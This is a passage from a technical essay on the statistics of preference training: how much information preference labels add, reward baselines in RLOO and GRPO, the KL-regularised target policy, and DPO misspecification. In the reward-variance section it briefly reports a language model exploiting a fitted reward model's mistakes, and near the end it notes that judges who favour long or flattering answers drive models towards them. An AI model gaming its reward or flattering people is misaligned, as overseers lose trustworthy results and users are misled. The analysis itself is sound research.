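A number is more probable the closer it is to the centre, so a label in favour of $x$ is evidence that the centre lies on $x$'s side of the midpoint between $x$ and $y$. Suppose the true centre is 0 and the pair is 0.5 and 2. The gap is 1.875, and the labeller prefers 0.5 about 87% of the time. Somebody who didn't know the centre would conclude from a label in favour of 0.5 that the centre is probably below the midpoint, 1.25. But the two numbers are much stronger evidence about the centre than the label is.

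Each sample contributes one unit of information about the centre, so a pair contributes two. The derivative of the gap is $x-y$, so the label adds the average of $\sigma(\ell)\sigma(-\ell)(X-Y)^2$, which Jourdan and colleagues calculate as 0.17 per sample, or 0.34 per pair. Total information rises from 2 to about 2.34, and the variance falls by about 15%. A developer could get the same precision without paying labellers by collecting 17% more pairs.

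With 50 pairs, for instance, the samples-only estimate is the average of 100 numbers and has a standard deviation of 0.100. Adding the 50 labels reduces the standard deviation to about 0.092.

### A ceiling on the gain

Preferences cannot help much more for other distributions than they do for the bell curve, at least when the reward is exactly the log-probability. The following bound shows this. It is not in the paper, but it follows from Lemma 3.1 in two steps.

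First, $\sigma(\ell)\sigma(-\ell)$ is never greater than $1/4$, so the label adds at most $\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top]$. Next, when the reward is the log-probability, the gradient of the gap is

$$\nabla\ell = \nabla\log p_\theta(x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y).$$

The two terms on the right are independent and average zero at the true parameter. The average square of their difference is therefore the sum of their average squares, which is exactly the information in the two samples. So

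$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{total}} \preceq \tfrac54\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{samples}},$$

where $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds for every direction in which the parameters can vary. Labelling every pair adds at most 25% to the information and removes at most 20% of the variance.

The South Africa example comes close to this limit. If a share $p$ of pages name Ramaphosa, the gain in information is exactly $p(1-p)$, which is 24% for $p = 0.4$ and 25% for $p = 0.5$, so no limit below 25% can hold for all distributions. Most distributions gain less, because many pairs are not close calls. In the table, the one-dimensional Gaussian figure uses the paper's constant, and the others are calculated directly with Lemma 3.1.

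| Distribution | Additional information from the labels | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, 40% and 60% | 24% | 19% |
| Laplace (a bell curve with a sharp peak), unknown centre | 19% | 16% |
| Gaussian, one dimension | 17% | 15% |
| Gaussian, 20 dimensions | 8% | 8% |
| Exponential (such as waiting times), unknown rate | 8% | 7% |
| Ceiling | 25% | 20% |

The gain shrinks in higher dimensions. Two random draws from a 20-dimensional Gaussian usually differ more in log-probability than two draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, so the labels are more predictable. For large $d$ the gain is about $0.4/\sqrt{d}$, which is 4% in 100 dimensions. Long answers from a language model can also differ greatly in log-probability, so this pattern is discouraging for the theory.

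In the exponential case, the smaller of two numbers always has the higher probability density, whatever the rate. A labeller who made no mistakes would always choose the smaller number, and Jourdan and Flammarion point out that such labels don't help estimate the rate. Noisy labels carry some information because the labeller errs less often when the rate is high, so all of the 8% comes from the frequency of mistakes.

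### What the ceiling depends on

The 25% limit holds at the model's own noise scale, where a difference of 1 in log-probability counts as a difference of 1 in reward. If labellers are more decisive, so that the reward is $c$ times the log-probability, the limit on the additional information becomes $c^2/4$ of the information in the samples, which is 100% for $c = 2$.

The actual gain grows more slowly than the bound. In the one-dimensional Gaussian case, labellers with $c = 1$ choose the sample with the higher reward about 63% of the time. With $c = 2$ they choose it about 71% of the time, and the gain is 48% by numerical integration. With $c = 10$ they choose it about 88% of the time, and the labels add roughly three times as much information as the samples contain. The gain has no upper limit as the noise disappears. If labellers always prefer the sample with the higher reward, their labels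 can rule out some parameter values completely. Jourdan and colleagues prove that in cases such as the Gaussian, an estimator that uses this has an error that falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

A smaller multiplier has the opposite effect. In DPO's formula, the multiplier is $\beta$. If labellers followed that formula with $\beta = 0.1$, and the answers came from the distribution the developer was trying to estimate, the labels could add at most 0.25%.

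The 25% ceiling also assumes one label per pair of examples. A quarter of a pair is half an example, so a comparison in this model is worth at most half an example answer, and about a third of one in the Gaussian case. A developer with ten times as many comparisons as examples could therefore gain far more than 25%.

Comparisons usually cost less to collect than good examples, so this exchange rate makes the mechanism more plausible economically than the percentages suggest. If a comparison costs a tenth as much as an example and is worth a third of one, spending a fixed budget on comparisons gives a more precise estimate. Preference training would then make sense even if variance reduction were its only benefit. But the savings would not explain why preference-trained models continue to beat models that imitate plenty of examples.

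In large samples, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one is about $k/(2N)$ for a model with $k$ parameters and $N$ examples. If the labels add at most 25% to the information in every direction of parameter space, this divergence falls by at most a fifth. That reduction is useful when the divergence is large, but negligible when the model already imitates its examples well.

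A one-fifth reduction in KL divergence can't be converted directly into points on a benchmark. A small change in probabilities could change many answers from wrong to right, and language models have so many parameters that the large-sample formula may not describe them at all. Still, the theory makes the testable prediction that if noisy comparisons only added precision at this scale, a developer who labelled every pair could match the result by adding a quarter more examples of the same kind.

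In the Olmo team's control experiment, training the model further to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score. This doesn't settle how much a more precise estimate can explain, because those answers seem to have been worse than the original examples rather than more of the same kind.

### A small advantage that was missing in simulation

Jourdan and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated Gaussian data in 1 and 20 dimensions, with up to 10,000 pairs. They drew each coordinate of the true centre at random between 1 and 2, then measured each estimate's distance from that centre. The estimator that used noisy preferences was less accurate than the one that didn't use them.

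The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data, so this result doesn't contradict it. But 10,000 pairs is a lot for estimating one number, and the large-sample formulas should be accurate at that size. According to those formulas, labels should reduce the typical error by about 7% in one dimension and about 4% in 20 dimensions. Random variation between simulation runs or numerical error can hide an effect that small, so the result may be better evidence of the effect's size than of its direction.

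A later experiment supports this reading. Jourdan and Flammarion replaced comparisons with noisy good-or-bad labels on single samples. A sample's reward was its log-probability plus a fixed threshold, which they set so that half the samples were truly good. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times in one dimension and 100 times in higher dimensions, again with up to 10,000 samples. The estimator that used the noisy labels slightly outperformed the one that didn't.

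The argument for the 25% ceiling applies to these labels too, because the factor $\sigma(r)\sigma(-r)$ is again at most $1/4$ and the gradient of a sample's reward is the gradient of its log-probability. Numerical integration for the one-dimensional setting gives a gain of about 17% in information, the same as for comparisons. The theory therefore predicts equal benefits from noisy labels and comparisons, although the simulations gave opposite results for the two. Most likely, noisy labels do help a little, but the benefit is hard to see even under ideal conditions.

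For noisy comparisons at this scale, the paper's conclusion that greater precision "does not fully explain" the gains in language models is therefore cautious. A 15% or 20% reduction in variance is real, but it is far from obvious that it explains a doubling of the win rate.

### What the model takes for granted

Jourdan and colleagues call their assumptions "restrictive". The most important one for language models is that the samples come from the distribution the labellers prefer. Both estimates approach the same $\theta^*$ as the data grow, so if the samples come from the wrong distribution, labels of this kind only help the developer estimate that distribution with less data.

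In the South Africa example, imitating 100 web answers gave a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.0024. If a developer arranges the answers in 50 pairs and labels each pair, the variance falls to about 0.0019, and the total error falls from 0.3624 to 0.3619. This reduction is close to the ceiling, but the model still names Zuma about six times in ten.

Real labellers evidently don't follow the model's rule of using log-probability as the reward. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and no term is positive, so long answers tend to have low log-probabilities. Labellers who followed the rule would therefore tend to prefer short answers, but the participants in PRISM-X tended to prefer long ones. The pairs for the Olmo models also break the rule, because in many of those pairs the label depended on which of two Qwen models had written the answer.

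If the labellers have a different standard, the preference-based estimator behaves differently too. Return to the labellers of whom 82% prefer the Ramaphosa answer, although only 40% of pages name him. A developer who minimises $L_{\text{SP}}$ now fits one probability $p$ to two conflicting sources. Each pair contains two samples, and 48% of pairs contain one answer of each kind, so that there is something to compare. With unlimited data the estimate approaches

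$$p = \frac{2\times 0.40 + 0.48\times 0.82}{2+0.48} \approx 0.48.$$

The squared bias falls from 0.36 to about 0.27. This drop is more than a hundred times the 0.0005 reduction that the labels produced through greater precision, and it does not disappear as the data grow. It arises only because the labellers want something other than what the pages contain, a difference that the model of Jourdan and colleagues rules out.

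## Less noisy training gradients and what they leave unchanged

RLHF has gradient noise from sampling answers, no matter how precisely a developer has estimated the reward. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes much of this noise, which makes training faster and steadier but doesn't change which model is best under the reward.

### Why a baseline leaves the average alone

Leave out the KL penalty for now, so that the goal is simply a high average reward $J(\theta)$. The simple rule from the South Africa example is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. Its average step is

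$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,s(y)\big], \qquad s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Statisticians call $s$ the score function, which has nothing to do with the score that a reward model gives. It is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled answer likelier. The average of the score function over the model's own answers is zero:

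$$\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If a developer subtracts a number $b$, known as a baseline, from every reward, the average training step stays the same. Probabilities always sum to one, so any increase for some answers is balanced by decreases for others, and $b$ is multiplied by the total of these changes, which is zero. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that $b$ may depend on the prompt and even on other sampled answers, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer whose reward it adjusts.

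Suppose a model gives one of two equally likely answers, with rewards of 11 and 10. Its only parameter is the first answer's logit, which the sigmoid function turns into that answer's probability. The score function is $0.5$ if the model samples the first answer and $-0.5$ if it samples the second. Each step is the reward times the score function, so it is either $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ or $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. The average step is 0.25, which correctly raises the probability of the better answer, but the standard deviation is 5.25. A developer would have to average 441 samples to reduce the standard deviation to 0.25.

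With a baseline of 10.5, the rewards become $0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the step is 0.25 whichever answer the model samples. One sample now estimates the step more accurately than 441 did before. No baseline can remove all the noise for a real model with many possible answers, but a large constant in the rewards still adds noise and no useful information.

### What a comparison cancels

The right baseline differs between prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with rewards of 11 and 10, and half are hard, with rewards of 1 and 0. A single baseline for all of them would be 5.5, so steps on either kind of prompt would be 2.75 or −2.25, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A separate baseline for each prompt, 10.5 for the easy ones and 0.5 for the hard ones, removes that noise as well.

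Sampling two answers to the same prompt supplies such a baseline automatically, since each answer's reward can serve as the baseline for the other. The average of the two steps is

$$\tfrac12\,\big(R_1 - R_2\big)\big(s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big).$$

Anything that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A hard prompt may lower both rewards, for instance, or a strict rater may give 6 and 5 where a lenient one gives 11 and 10, a difference of 1 in either case. In the example, the step is zero when the two samples are identical, which happens half the time, and 0.5 otherwise. The average step is again 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 3.7 for two samples without a baseline.

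Human comparisons have the same advantage at the labelling stage, because a labeller who only picks the better answer doesn't have to decide how generously to score. But habits that affect the two answers differently don't cancel. If a labeller favours longer answers, that changes the measured difference between the two answers, and no baseline corrects it.

### Leave-one-out baselines and their descendants

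REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ answers per prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each answer. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to RLHF and compared it with PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards for use as baselines.

With four samples per prompt, RLOO produced Reddit summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries 77.9% of the time. REINFORCE with a single running average as its baseline reached 70.7%, and PPO reached 67.6%. On a set of assistant dialogues from Anthropic, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 64.1%, 55.3% and 32.0%. RLOO's lead over the running average comes from both the better baseline and the additional samples. PPO's result on the dialogues may reflect a run that went wrong, because its answers averaged only 17 tokens, compared with 61 for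 RLOO.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested how much gradient noise mattered. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that reduces noise further by relying on predicted rewards for unfinished answers, which introduces bias. Reward rose higher the less they used $\lambda$ to reduce noise, and the noisiest, unbiased setting did best. They attribute this to pretraining and SFT, after which a model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are fairly stable. Reducing noise without adding bias helped, but the remaining noise was not a bad enough problem to justify adding bias to reduce it.

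RLOO is still in use. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning with external tools, and *DecompRL* (2026), on modular code generation, extends it to goals that depend on several samples at once. A better-known relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Han and Hu show that Dr. GRPO's step equals RLOO's times $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size, so the two differ only in step size.

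They also recall an older result that the best baseline is usually not the mean reward but $\mathbb{E}[R\,\|s\|^2]/\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$, which gives more weight to the rewards of answers that move the parameters further. In the South Africa example, where the model names Ramaphosa with a probability of 0.4 and the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, the mean reward is 1.10 and the best baseline is 1.40. Subtracting the mean gives steps of 0.54 and 0.24, while subtracting 1.40 makes both steps 0.36. Long answers tend to have larger score functions, and length often correlates with reward, so Han and Hu think the mean may be far from optimal for language models. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a weighted baseline of this kind that also accounts for the KL penalty.

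GRPO's division by the standard deviation, however, changes what training aims for. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, GRPO with large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. A small gain in success rate on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time then counts about five times as much as an equal gain on one that it solves half the time. A model that could solve every prompt would maximise both quantities, but one that has to trade success on some prompts for success on others would strike a different balance under each objective.

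The shift can be larger when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation moved the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19 when diverse answers earned a bonus. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended up within 0.01 of the predicted probability. Dropping groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong also causes bias. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), right answers to hard prompts then get too little credit, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. Subtracting a proper baseline is therefore guaranteed to leave the training target unchanged, but some other common adjustments to rewards are not.

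### VRPO: a similar correction for a misspecified reward model

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a related technique, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), to fitting preferences. VRPO too subtracts a quantity whose average the developer knows, but it reduces estimator variance rather than gradient noise.

The method is meant for misspecified models, which cannot match the labellers' preferences with any parameters. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three preferences. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise gives every answer the same reward. If the sample contains extra A–B pairs, A gets a higher reward than B. The estimated rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect, even when the labels for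 each pair split exactly 70–30.

VRPO reduces this dependence with an auxiliary preference model, a second and possibly more flexible model of what labellers choose. Write $D_i$ for a prompt with its two answers, $\ell_\theta(D_i,Z_i)$ for the usual loss on label $Z_i$, and $\bar\ell_\theta(D_i)$ for that loss averaged over the labels the auxiliary model predicts. The loss has three terms:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\theta(D_i,Z_i) - \bar\ell_\theta(D_i) + \mathbb{E}_{D^*}\,\bar\ell_\theta(D^*)\Big].$$

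In the last term, $D^*$ is the same prompt with fresh answers from the reference model. If the collected answers also came from that model, the second and third terms cancel on average, even if the auxiliary model is wrong. Together, they only correct for an unrepresentative sample of pairs. In the A–B–C case, the second term removes much of the effect of the extra A–B pairs, and the third adds back the effect of the correct share.

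This explains why VRPO brings no large-sample gain when the original model is correctly specified. A model that can match every preference doesn't have to fit some pairs worse to fit others better, so the mix of pairs doesn't change what it converges to. VRPO and the ordinary method also approach the same limit as the data grow.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 77% to 81% of the time on Anthropic's dialogues. The gain on Reddit summaries was modest, and the win rate against PPO ranged from 48% to 64%. The dialogue result is striking for a method meant only to reduce variance, but the theory assumes that the developer knows the distribution the collected answers came from. If the developer has only an approximation of it, the two extra terms may not cancel, and the model may also learn something new from the auxiliary model's labels on fresh answers. The win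 rate alone can't show how much of the gain came from lower variance.

### Variance that training needs

Noise in the gradient slows training, but so does a lack of variation in the rewards. The average step is the covariance between the reward and the score function. If the rewards of the model's likely answers are nearly equal, there is little for the score function to covary with. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise:

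$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R)\;\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}.$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ is the reward variance, which measures how much the rewards vary across the model's own answers to one prompt. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses this bound to justify training a learned cost function to have a higher variance. The table applies the bound to two equally likely answers.

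| Rewards | Baseline | Reward variance | Average step | Standard deviation of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10.6 and 10.4 | none | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.25 |
| 10.6 and 10.4 | 10.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

The baseline changes only the last column. When the rewards are closer together, the average step shrinks to a fifth of its size, and no baseline can restore it.

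Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. Their proof assumes exact gradients, so noise does not cause the slowness. They also prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be arbitrarily slow to train with, because ranking does not determine the size of the gaps between their rewards.

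To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They fitted five reward models to its labels and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. They put these six models and the true reward on a common scale, because multiplying rewards by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred. The squeezed model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with fitted models with variances of up to 0.63. The fitted model with the highest variance ranked only 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly.

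For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a fitted reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training on a fitted model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the language model began to exploit the fitted model's mistakes. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Seven reward functions are few for a correlation, especially when one was built to separate accuracy from variance, but the theory predicts the same pattern.

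High reward variance does not help if the reward model separates answers for the wrong reasons. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward but not the largest in the true reward. Initial variance can also be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case in which the true reward starts with higher variance than a reward that wrongly rates a mediocre answer as bad. The true reward draws the model towards the mediocre answer, and once the model gives that answer nearly every time, the reward variance collapses and progress stalls. The incorrect reward leads the model straight to the best answer.

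### The same optimum within a limited budget

The argument for baselines still holds with a KL penalty, because a developer can subtract each answer's share of the penalty from its reward and use the same proof. The best model is therefore the same with or without a baseline.

A particular run may still fail to get there. In the two-answer example, a raw step of −5 at a step size of 1 would cut the better answer's probability from 50% to 0.7%, and recovery would be very slow because the model would hardly ever sample that answer again. With the baseline, the first step raises the probability to 56%. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) argues that limiting such large steps is the main benefit of a baseline. For natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each step, it proves that the baseline ensures training reaches the best policy, even though the variance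 is unbounded with or without it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues had already shown in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective don't fully determine how such training goes. These results concern simpler problems than language models, whose developers take small steps from a good starting point, but they suggest that even baselines do more than reduce variance.

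RLHF runs are short, often only a few epochs, so a method that learns faster may well finish with a better model.

Noise reduction explains differences between reinforcement-learning methods better than it explains why preference training outperforms imitation. Neither SFT nor DPO on a fixed set of pairs samples answers from the model during training, so neither has the noise that these baselines remove. The large gains of the Olmo models at the DPO stage must therefore have another cause.

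## Training towards a different target

Preference training may also improve models by changing the target. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the writers' mixture of good and bad answers, while RLHF trains the model to produce a larger share of the answers that judges rate highly. If this explains the gains, they should remain even when the developer knows every probability and reward exactly and has nothing left to estimate.

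### The best model under the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to construct DPO. For a single prompt, the objective averages the reward minus the KL penalty over the model's own answers. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

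The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions.

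According to the formula, raising an answer's reward by one unit multiplies its odds relative to another answer by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, however high its reward.

### A gain with nothing left to estimate

Suppose that 60% of writers answer a prompt vaguely, 30% adequately and 10% excellently, and that these answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. An SFT model trained on unlimited examples reproduces the three shares exactly. Its mean reward is $0.3\times1 + 0.1\times2 = 0.5$.

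We now use that model as the reference. With $\beta = 1$, we multiply the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| Model | Vague | Adequate | Excellent | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |
| RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 |
| RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 |
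| RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

Estimator variance is zero in every row, so none of the improvement comes from a more precise estimate.

The gain depends on how much the writers' answers vary in quality. For large $\beta$, the mean reward rises by about the reference model's reward variance divided by $\beta$, which is $0.45/\beta$ here. If all the answers were equally good, training would not raise the mean reward. This may partly explain why DPO barely changed the 32B Olmo Think model's already high MATH score.

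### The two directions of KL divergence

SFT and RLHF also differ in how they treat a target that the model cannot match exactly. As Korbak and colleagues point out, SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, while RLHF minimises the divergence from the model to $\pi^*$. The SFT divergence is an average over the data, so it is large whenever the model gives low probability to something the writers wrote. The RLHF divergence is an average over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model writes things that are rare under $\pi^*$, but leaving out some of the good answers adds little to it.

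If the model can represent the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same place, so the direction matters only when it can't. Suppose half the writers say the next town is "5 miles" away and half say "8 kilometres", but the model is so limited that it chooses the number and the unit independently. Imitation trains it to choose each number and each unit half the time. That is the closest match to the data this model can achieve, but half its answers are wrong, such as "5 kilometres".

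If this model is the reference for RLHF, with a reward of 4 for a correct distance, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$, then 98% of the answers under $\pi^*$ are correct, split evenly between the two units. The limited model can't reproduce that mixture, so it does best under the RLHF objective by using one unit almost all the time, which makes about 96% of its answers correct. If a developer sampled answers from $\pi^*$ and trained the model to imitate them, half of its answers would still be wrong, because each number and each unit would appear in half of the examples.

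Real language models choose the unit after writing the number, so they avoid this mistake, but no model of finite size can match everything in its training text. When the limited model concentrates on some good answers, its outputs become less varied, and it practically never uses the other unit.

There is some evidence that the target matters more than the direction of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the divergence in the other direction, from a target of this kind to the model, and achieved results comparable to those of RLHF. They also note that maximising reward with no KL term drives a model towards a single answer and makes its text less fluent and less varied. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a good target distribution, and that reinforcement learning is only one way of doing so.

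### Reaching the same target by imitation

If the improvement comes from the target, imitation should do equally well on corrected examples, and in theory it does. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that weighting each example's SFT loss by its reward, and dropping examples without a positive reward, trains the model towards the data distribution multiplied by the reward. In the three-answer case, the products are 0, 0.3 and 0.2, which normalize to a target of 60% adequate and 40% excellent answers. The mean reward is 1.4, higher than for RLHF with $\beta = 1$. Weighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ instead gives exactly $\pi^*$.

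Plain imitation lacks information about which examples are better. A developer can supply that information in several ways, so training towards a different target does not require comparisons or reinforcement learning.

Exponential weights have an advantage when the rewards come from comparisons, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all three rewards makes the simple reward weights nearly equal, and the target's mean reward, measured with the original rewards, falls from 1.4 to 0.54. The exponential weights stay the same because dividing by $Z$ cancels the constant.

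Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few excellent examples carry most of the total weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, 10,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 2,200 unweighted ones by the usual measure of effective sample size. The weighted model has higher estimator variance than the plain imitator, but its mean reward is about three times as high.

One round of filtering can stop short of the best answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarises Qin and Springenberg's result that SFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, and that this bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference. For the mixture of 60% adequate and 40% excellent answers, the bound is 0.99 while the true mean reward is 1.4. A model that always gave the excellent answer would have a mean reward of 2, but its bound would be minus infinity because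 it would assign zero probability to the adequate examples in the data. Qin and Springenberg address this by giving more weight to examples that are more likely under the current model than under the reference model.

Another remedy is to repeat the process. In methods such as STaR and ReST, the model writes new answers, and the developer filters them and trains the model to imitate those that remain. If the developer in the example applies the reward weights again to the trained model's answers, the mean reward rises to 1.57, and a third round raises it to 1.73.

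The experimental evidence is less favourable to imitation. In the Olmo team's control experiment, SFT on the preferred answers did worse than DPO on the pairs, but those answers were probably worse than the examples the model had already trained on. SFT on answers selected by a good filter from good candidates might have done much better.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with writing assistants. A user who corrects a draft may improve it only partly. Training the model to imitate the edited version makes that version the target, even if it is still far from the ideal answer. Treating the edit as a comparison assumes only that the new version is better than the old one. In tests with simulated users, the best results came from training models on the edits in several ways and learning during use which model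 needed the fewest corrections.

### When DPO misses the target

DPO and RLHF have the same best model if the language model can represent every distribution over answers, which no real model can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that without this assumption, DPO picks the model whose implied rewards best predict the preferences, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. If no model predicts all the preferences correctly, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

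Their counterexample has a good answer with a reward of 2, the best answer with a reward of 3 and a poor answer with a reward of 1. All three start out equally likely, so the mean reward is initially 2. The model has a single parameter, $\theta$, and the probabilities of the good, best and poor answers are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. Making the good answer more likely therefore makes the best answer less likely.

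When nearly all the comparisons are between the good answer and the poor one, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the best answer drops from 33% to 9%, and the mean reward falls to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model lowers $\theta$ and reaches a mean reward of about 2.42. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO also lowers $\theta$, but the mean reward reaches only about 2.17. The comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and are unlimited in number, so the failure is not caused by noise or scarce data.

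RLHF does better here because the reward model doesn't share the language model's limitation. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO can also outperform RLHF. With unlimited data, RLHF is at least as good as DPO when only the language model is too limited, and DPO is at least as good as RLHF when only the reward model is. When both are too limited, either method can win. If the language model is the limiting factor, collecting new comparisons during training does not always let DPO match RLHF.

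They confirmed the first two results on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, by freezing half of the language model's layers in one experiment and most of the reward model's layers in another. They also argue that the language model is more likely than the reward model to fall short, because a reward model has to score only finished answers, whereas a language model has to predict after each token how good the finished answer will be.

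A larger experiment suggests that the problem matters in practice. Gopalan and colleagues' corrected method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training answer. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the model cannot represent, and a penalty keeps them from accounting for the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a public set of chat comparisons and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs of right and wrong MMLU-Pro answers, accuracy reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

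The extra numbers may also help for other reasons, so a better target may not explain all of that difference. Ivison and colleagues found that switching between DPO and PPO changed scores much less than switching datasets did. DPO's misses are therefore probably secondary to the main effect in most pipelines, though the counterexample gives one reason the choice of pairs matters so much.

### What the judges reward

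The formula for $\pi^*$ works the same way whether the reward reflects quality or a habit of the judges. Suppose the vague answer in the three-answer example is long or flattering, and the judges give it an extra point for that. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ then raises the mean true reward from 0.5 to only 0.72, instead of 1.06. If the judges give it two extra points, the mean true reward falls to 0.38, below that of plain imitation. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces it further, to 0.32.

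Judges also disagree about what is better. Korbak and colleagues report that pairs of labellers agreed 68% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries and 72% in the InstructGPT project. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time in the work on summaries and 63% in Anthropic's work on assistants. The Bradley-Terry model can produce similar figures, since with a reward gap of 1.5, two labellers agree $0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 70\%$ of the time. But the same figure could come from labellers with firm and conflicting tastes, in which case $\pi^*$ is a compromise between them and may not be what any of them wanted. The labellers in these projects were also a narrow group, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia.

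### What rankings leave out

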